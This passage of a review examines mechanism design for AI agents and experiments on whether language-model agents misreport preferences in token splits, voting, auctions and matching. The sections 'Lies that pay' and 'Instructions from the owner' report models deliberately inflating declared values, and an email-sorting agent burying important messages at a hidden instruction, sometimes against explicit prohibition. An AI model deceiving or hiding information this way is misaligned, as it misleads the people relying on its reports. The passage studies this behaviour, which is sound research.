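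A test on real political questions has the same limit. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked Californians about four propositions, including one that would have required police to check immigration status. Each person divided 100 points among the four by importance, and 306 of them also cast a bonus vote. About three quarters of those 306 used it on the proposition they had given the most points.

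The bonus votes changed none of the four results. Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing people at random from their sample. The bonus vote captured 29 percent of the gain that majority voting had missed, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the bonus vote let a minority win, the total points on the winning sides fell in 28 percent of cases. Casella and Sanchez note that the points measure intensity only relative to the four propositions on the list.

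### A currency for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes equal budgets for AI agents that act on behalf of people. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. Users could receive more currency at regular intervals. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One accepts currency from the other to give way, and can spend it later on a request that matters more to its user.

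The argument for equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his envy test if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. Suppose two users start with 100 units each. One user's agent buys a night of computing for 70, and the other's buys a dataset for 40. If the first user would rather have had the dataset and the 60 units left over, their agent could have bid more than 40 for the dataset. Each user judges both shares by their own preferences, so nobody has to compare one user's satisfaction with another's.

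The test suits resources that agents can divide among themselves better than it suits a group decision. If several agents must follow one plan, they all get the same result, but an agent that spent currency on it has less left than one that did not. The agent that spent currency would therefore always prefer the other's position, even if it got the plan it wanted.

Tomašev and colleagues see several risks in their own proposal:

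- More capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy, so equal budgets would not make users equal. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants already negotiate better deals.
- People who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would have no say.
- One person could pose as many users and collect an allowance for each. Giving currency to users instead of agents removes the gain from simply copying an agent, but the system must then check that every user is a different human being, for example by scanning irises or having verified people vouch for one another.
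- Trading the currency for ordinary money could defeat its purpose, so regulators would have to control the exchange.

An agent must also understand its user well enough to bid sensibly, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that large bids may need extra approval. They report no experiment of their own and recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity.

*Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) describes a simulated online game in which 30 language-model agents with different player profiles traded a material for tokens, an artificial currency, over 200 steps. They paid an average of 6.86 tokens at auction and 6.46 when they bargained directly. The agents were buying things for themselves, so the prices don't show whether they would save tokens for the shared decisions that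 mattered most to them.

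## Tests of whether language-model agents misreport

The mechanisms described so far assume that an agent knows what each option is worth to it and picks the report that serves it best. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions on language models. A model may report falsely because it gains by doing so, because it misunderstands the rules, or because its owner instructed it to. A designer needs to know the reason because a charge can remove the gain from lying but doesn't help a model that misunderstands the charge.

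### Whether a model has one valuation to report

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that the larger the model, the better a single utility function described its choices, so larger models seem to have more consistent preferences. But the unit of such a function is still arbitrary. And if a model's choices change with the wording of its prompt, it may not have a single valuation to report.

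Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, roughly estimates how often this happens, using 500 games with known best moves. GPT-4 departed from the best move 15.7 percent of the time, and Guo attributes 1.9 percentage points of that to prompts that reversed its preferences. For three other models, such prompts accounted for 1.5 to 3.1 points. Most departures were therefore ordinary mistakes. The estimates are weak evidence about preferences that a model forms for itself, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the games had stated payoffs.

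The other experiments in this section also give each agent its preferences in the prompt. They test whether a model reports those preferences truthfully, but not whether it would have stable preferences if the prompt didn't supply any.

### Guo's argument against VCG

Guo argues that the VCG mechanism, which includes the Clarke tax, breaks when agents' preferences depend on their prompts. According to Guo's theorem, for two or more such agents and any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts leaves at least one agent for which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

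The proof gives agent 1 two possible prompts. Agent 1 prefers option A under its actual prompt and would prefer option B under the other. The proof sets the other agents' preferences so that A wins if agent 1 is honest and B wins if it reports the valuation it would have had under the other prompt. It concludes that the false report can leave agent 1 better off.

Suppose agent 1 values A at 3 and B at 0, but under the other prompt would value A at 0 and B at 10. The other agents together value A at 5 and B at 0.

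| Agent 1's report for A and B | Winner | Worth to agent 1 | Clarke tax | Payoff with the Clarke tax | Payoff in Guo's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 (honest) | A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 10 | B | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

The last two columns differ because the payment in the proof has the wrong sign. When B wins, the others lose 5. The Clarke tax charges agent 1 that amount, but Guo's formula pays it to agent 1, so the agent earns money by harming the others.

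With the sign corrected, the false report never benefits the agent, as the general proof for the Clarke tax shows. Guo's proof also doesn't really use the second prompt. Agent 1 keeps its actual prompt, and the second is only a source of numbers to submit. An agent with fixed preferences could submit the same numbers, so if the proof worked, it would show that VCG fails for every kind of agent.

The agent may still not have the valuation its owner wants it to have. Suppose the owner values A at 3 and B at 0, but an unlucky choice of words in the prompt leads the agent to value them at 0 and 10. The agent reports honestly, B wins, and the owner pays 5 for an outcome it didn't want. VCG has worked as designed, but on the wrong valuation. If two equally reasonable prompts produce opposite valuations, and the owner has no view of its own, then neither report is the true one, and no payment rule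 can resolve that. A designer could ask the agent for its valuations under several wordings before the vote, and treat large differences as a reason not to rely on the numbers.

### Lies that pay

The clearest evidence of deliberate lying comes from a task in which two agents split 100 tokens. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave each agent a private value and let the two talk for three rounds. Each agent then declared a value, and the program divided the tokens in proportion to the declarations. An agent that declares s while the other declares t gets

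100 × s/(s + t)

tokens. If the true values are 1 and 100, the first agent gets about 1 token by being honest, 50 by declaring 100, and 90 by declaring 900. There is no upper limit on declarations.

The researchers ran this task 5,400 times with six models, always with the same model in both seats. They counted a declaration as a lie if it exceeded the true value by more than 10 percent. They set the expected penalty for a false declaration at 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 roughly cancels the gain from lying when the true values are furthest apart, and a penalty of 250 exceeds the gain from any lie.

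At 250, five of the six models almost stopped lying. These five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed its behaviour, so its low overall lying rate is not a sign that it weighed the consequences. It lied in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, the lowest rate among the reasoning models. Overstatements of more than 200 points made up 6 percent of Claude's lies and 1 percent of Llama's, but between 76 and 100 percent of those told by the other four models.

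A model that lies when it benefits from lying and stops when it doesn't is responding to the payoffs, as the theory of charges assumes. The size of the penalty affected lying 2.2 times as much as the wording of the instructions did, and the gap between the two true values had little effect. But the penalty was only a sentence in the prompt, and no model gained or lost anything outside the conversation.

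The models also overstated in another of the study's tasks, which closely resembled score voting. Five agents rated four candidates from 0 to 20 on several criteria, and one agent had a private tie to one candidate. When its instructions permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the candidate it was tied to 19.7 points higher than comparable ones, nearly the largest gap the scale allowed.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that telling a model how it will be judged has almost no effect unless the payoffs themselves change, but their committee task is an exception. The incentive in that task was also only a statement about how the agent's performance would be measured, yet its effect was 0.181 on their scale, compared with 0.250 for the token penalty and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four tasks. A sentence such as "you are graded on accuracy" may therefore affect what agents report,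 but a designer can't count on it to keep the reports honest.

A model's honesty in one procedure is also a poor predictor of its honesty in another. Across five of the tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products.

### Finding a ballot that pays

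An agent can also lie to get a better result and fail because it miscalculated. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes these cases. A model is one of five voters choosing among three to five options. It sees its own preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order that breaks ties. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would give the model a better result than an honest ballot.

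Suppose two of the others vote for A and two for B, ties go to A, and the model ranks the options C, B, A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so A wins. A vote for B makes B win, which the model prefers. A vote for A is also dishonest but gains nothing, so the test counts it as a near miss.

The benchmark has 600 elections, and in exactly half of them a voter can get a better outcome by lying. Models face each election under four prompts: one asks for a sincere vote, another asks for the best achievable winner, a third stresses that honest voting matters, and the last casts the model as an expert in voting theory. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the design and the results of simple comparison strategies, but no results for language models, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how often models vote strategically.

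The comparison figures are still useful, because they show how often confusion alone would look like strategy. This is how often a randomly chosen ballot improves the result when a profitable lie exists:

| Voting rule | Random ballots that pay |
|---|---|
| Hare rule (instant runoff) | 29.9% |
| Plurality, one vote each | 26.9% |
| Copeland, most head-to-head wins | 21.7% |
| Approval voting | 18.7% |
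| Borda count | 12.8% |
| All five rules | 22.0% |

A model that finds a profitable ballot 25 percent of the time may therefore be guessing. The elections where no lie is profitable provide a second check, because a random ballot is dishonest in 92.8 percent of them, while a model that calculates correctly has no reason to lie.

The Hare rule comes first in this table, although it was the least vulnerable rule in Green-Armytage's simulations. The two results don't conflict, because the benchmark includes the same number of vulnerable elections for every rule and so doesn't measure how often each rule produces them.

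### False bids that cannot pay

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so an agent can't gain by misstating its value, whatever the others bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an agent should bid less than its value. Comparing bids under the two rules helps to separate profitable misreporting from mistakes.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared language models' bids with people's. The September 2026 revision covers five models. In second-price auctions, people usually bid too much. Claude 3.5 Haiku did too, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B usually bid too little. Like people, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude came closer to the theoretically best bid in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid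 almost exactly what theory recommends. It behaved like the agents in the proofs, which bid honestly when that is their best strategy and otherwise bid less than the item is worth to them.

The models' written plans help explain the low bids. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had each model write a short plan before it bid. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid slightly below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66 percent of its plans in first-price auctions, 68 percent in second-price auctions and 60 percent in third-price auctions. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of its value under all three rules. With three bidders whose values are evenly spread, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price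 auction and twice the value in a third-price auction.

These models were trying to gain, but they applied the rule of a different auction. When a plan named an amount, that amount correlated with the actual bid at between 0.97 and 0.99, so the error was already in the plan.

A designer who checks only who won an auction may also miss false bids that don't change the winner. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which no agent could gain by misstating its value. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the agent with the highest value won in all 30 trials with each of two models. As that agent, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The agent wins and pays the same price with any bid above 65, so these errors made no difference. If a rival had valued the item at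 85 and bid that amount, a bid of 75 would have given the item to the wrong agent.

### Interfaces that prevent mistakes

If a model misreports because it misunderstands the rules, a clearer presentation should help even when the payoffs stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing sealed bids with an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at each step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out, so the result should be the same as in a second-price auction.

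The clock makes it easier to see that honesty is safe. Suppose an agent values the item at 30 and the price has reached 20. Leaving gives it 0, and staying until the price reaches 30 can't give it less. With a sealed bid, an honest bid of 30 could win nothing, while a bid of 25 could win the item almost for free. To see that 25 is never better, the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. Economists call a mechanism like the clock obviously strategy-proof, because even the worst result of following the honest strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

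The table shows how far the average bid was from the true value, for values between $0 and $49.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models improved. Guo also recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms to address prompt-dependent preferences. The clock auction reduces mistakes about how to act on a valuation, but it can't show which of two prompts produced the right valuation.

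Changing the text around a sealed bid also helped, but only some changes did. These are the average errors, counting bids that were too high and too low alike:

| Text added to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of outcomes, noting that the bid doesn't set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A note that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
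| A request to consider what others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Telling the model the useful fact worked better than asking it to think harder. Asking it to consider other bidders made things worse, probably because this drew its attention to something that doesn't matter in a second-price auction. The evidence for the two helpful texts is moderate, since each result is significant alone but falls just short of the usual threshold after correcting for the 20 texts in the study.

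The note about winning and paying improved the models' bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The request to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned a worst case from 2 to 43 percent, with no clear effect on the bids. An auditor reading the agents' reasons would therefore have misjudged which text improved the bids.

### Matching markets

Agents also make mistakes when they submit rankings. In deferred acceptance, a common way to assign students to schools, each student first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. A rejection doesn't reduce a student's chances elsewhere, so ranking schools honestly is the best strategy.

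When ranking four schools, the four models in *Engineering Simplicity* put 4.2 percent of pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. Adding a note that a rejection only moves the student to their next choice reduced this to 0.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a series of simple questions, such as whether a given school is the student's favourite among those left. Gemini and GPT-4o then made no errors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 8.2 percent of its decisions wrong. The error rate for rankings counts pairs and the one for questions counts decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions work better than a ranking.

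Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that language models report their preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments. They also found that a strategy-proof rule, under which lying never helps, doesn't always produce more honesty. Top trading cycles, in which participants exchange places until nobody wants to trade, is strategy-proof. Yet the models were sometimes at least as truthful under a modified version of deferred acceptance that gives up strategy-proofness to produce better matches. Strategy-proofness is therefore a poor predictor of how often these models tell the truth, perhaps because many of them are honest by default and lie mainly when they are confused.

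### Instructions from the owner

An agent's owner can change what the agent reports by rewording its instructions, without changing its preferences or the rules. In the token task, the instructions ranged from a demand for honesty to a statement that misrepresentation is a legitimate tactic, and agents lied more when the wording was more permissive.

Zaman and colleagues studied such instructions more directly in a task where an agent sorts a product manager's email. A hidden instruction from the company discouraged the agent from passing on messages about one topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers measured how much more often the agent buried important messages on that topic than on others. When the instructions explicitly allowed the agent to hide these messages, the difference was 72 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 25 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Llama showed a difference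 of 20 points even when its instructions prohibited treating the topic differently. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in nearly every version of the email task, but it lied in 11.9 percent of cases in the token task.

Some instructions increase an agent's influence without any false report. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each agent represented a persona with its own preferred budget, and the agents discussed a budget for the whole group. The final budget was closer to a persona's own if the persona instructed its agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers also helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones, possibly because an exaggerated request can pull the group past what the persona wanted. An instruction to be more analytical had no significant effect.

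Influence also depended on factors unrelated to preferences. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. An owner could therefore gain influence by choosing a different model, even if every agent reported its preferences accurately.

The Clarke tax, a charge on the final vote, does not address this kind of influence because it takes the agents' reports as given. If agents talk before they vote, a long or stubborn message can change what the others report. A designer could limit the length of messages, vary the speaking order, or collect the reports before any discussion. The Clarke tax works better against an instruction to exaggerate a bid, because the owner who gives the instruction also pays the tax. Where exaggerating carries no charge, as in score voting, the owner has every reason to give that instruction.

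### Older and newer models

Most of the evidence on mistakes comes from older, less capable models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small Llama models. Zhu and colleagues chose their four models partly because those models still made enough errors to study. They also looked at newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and report that a better interface can help little when a model already bids close to truthfully. According to a language model that judged the written plans, 45 percent of the newer models' plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7 percent of the older models' plans. Underbidding in a simple second-price auction is therefore probably a temporary problem.

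The lies in the token task are less likely to disappear as models improve. The models that responded most to the penalty were the ones that reasoned about it, and the same ability lets a model find a lie that benefits it when there is no penalty. These models were also more recent, though all have since been surpassed. The exact models tested are not entirely clear, because the study's list of technical identifiers has an earlier GPT-5 for the model labelled GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for the one labelled DeepSeek V4 Pro.

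Of these studies, the one on agents that represent people used the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an owner's instructions still changed how much influence an agent had. More capable models may follow such instructions more effectively, so a designer who expects them should worry less about whether agents understand a simple auction and more about procedures that reward exaggeration.
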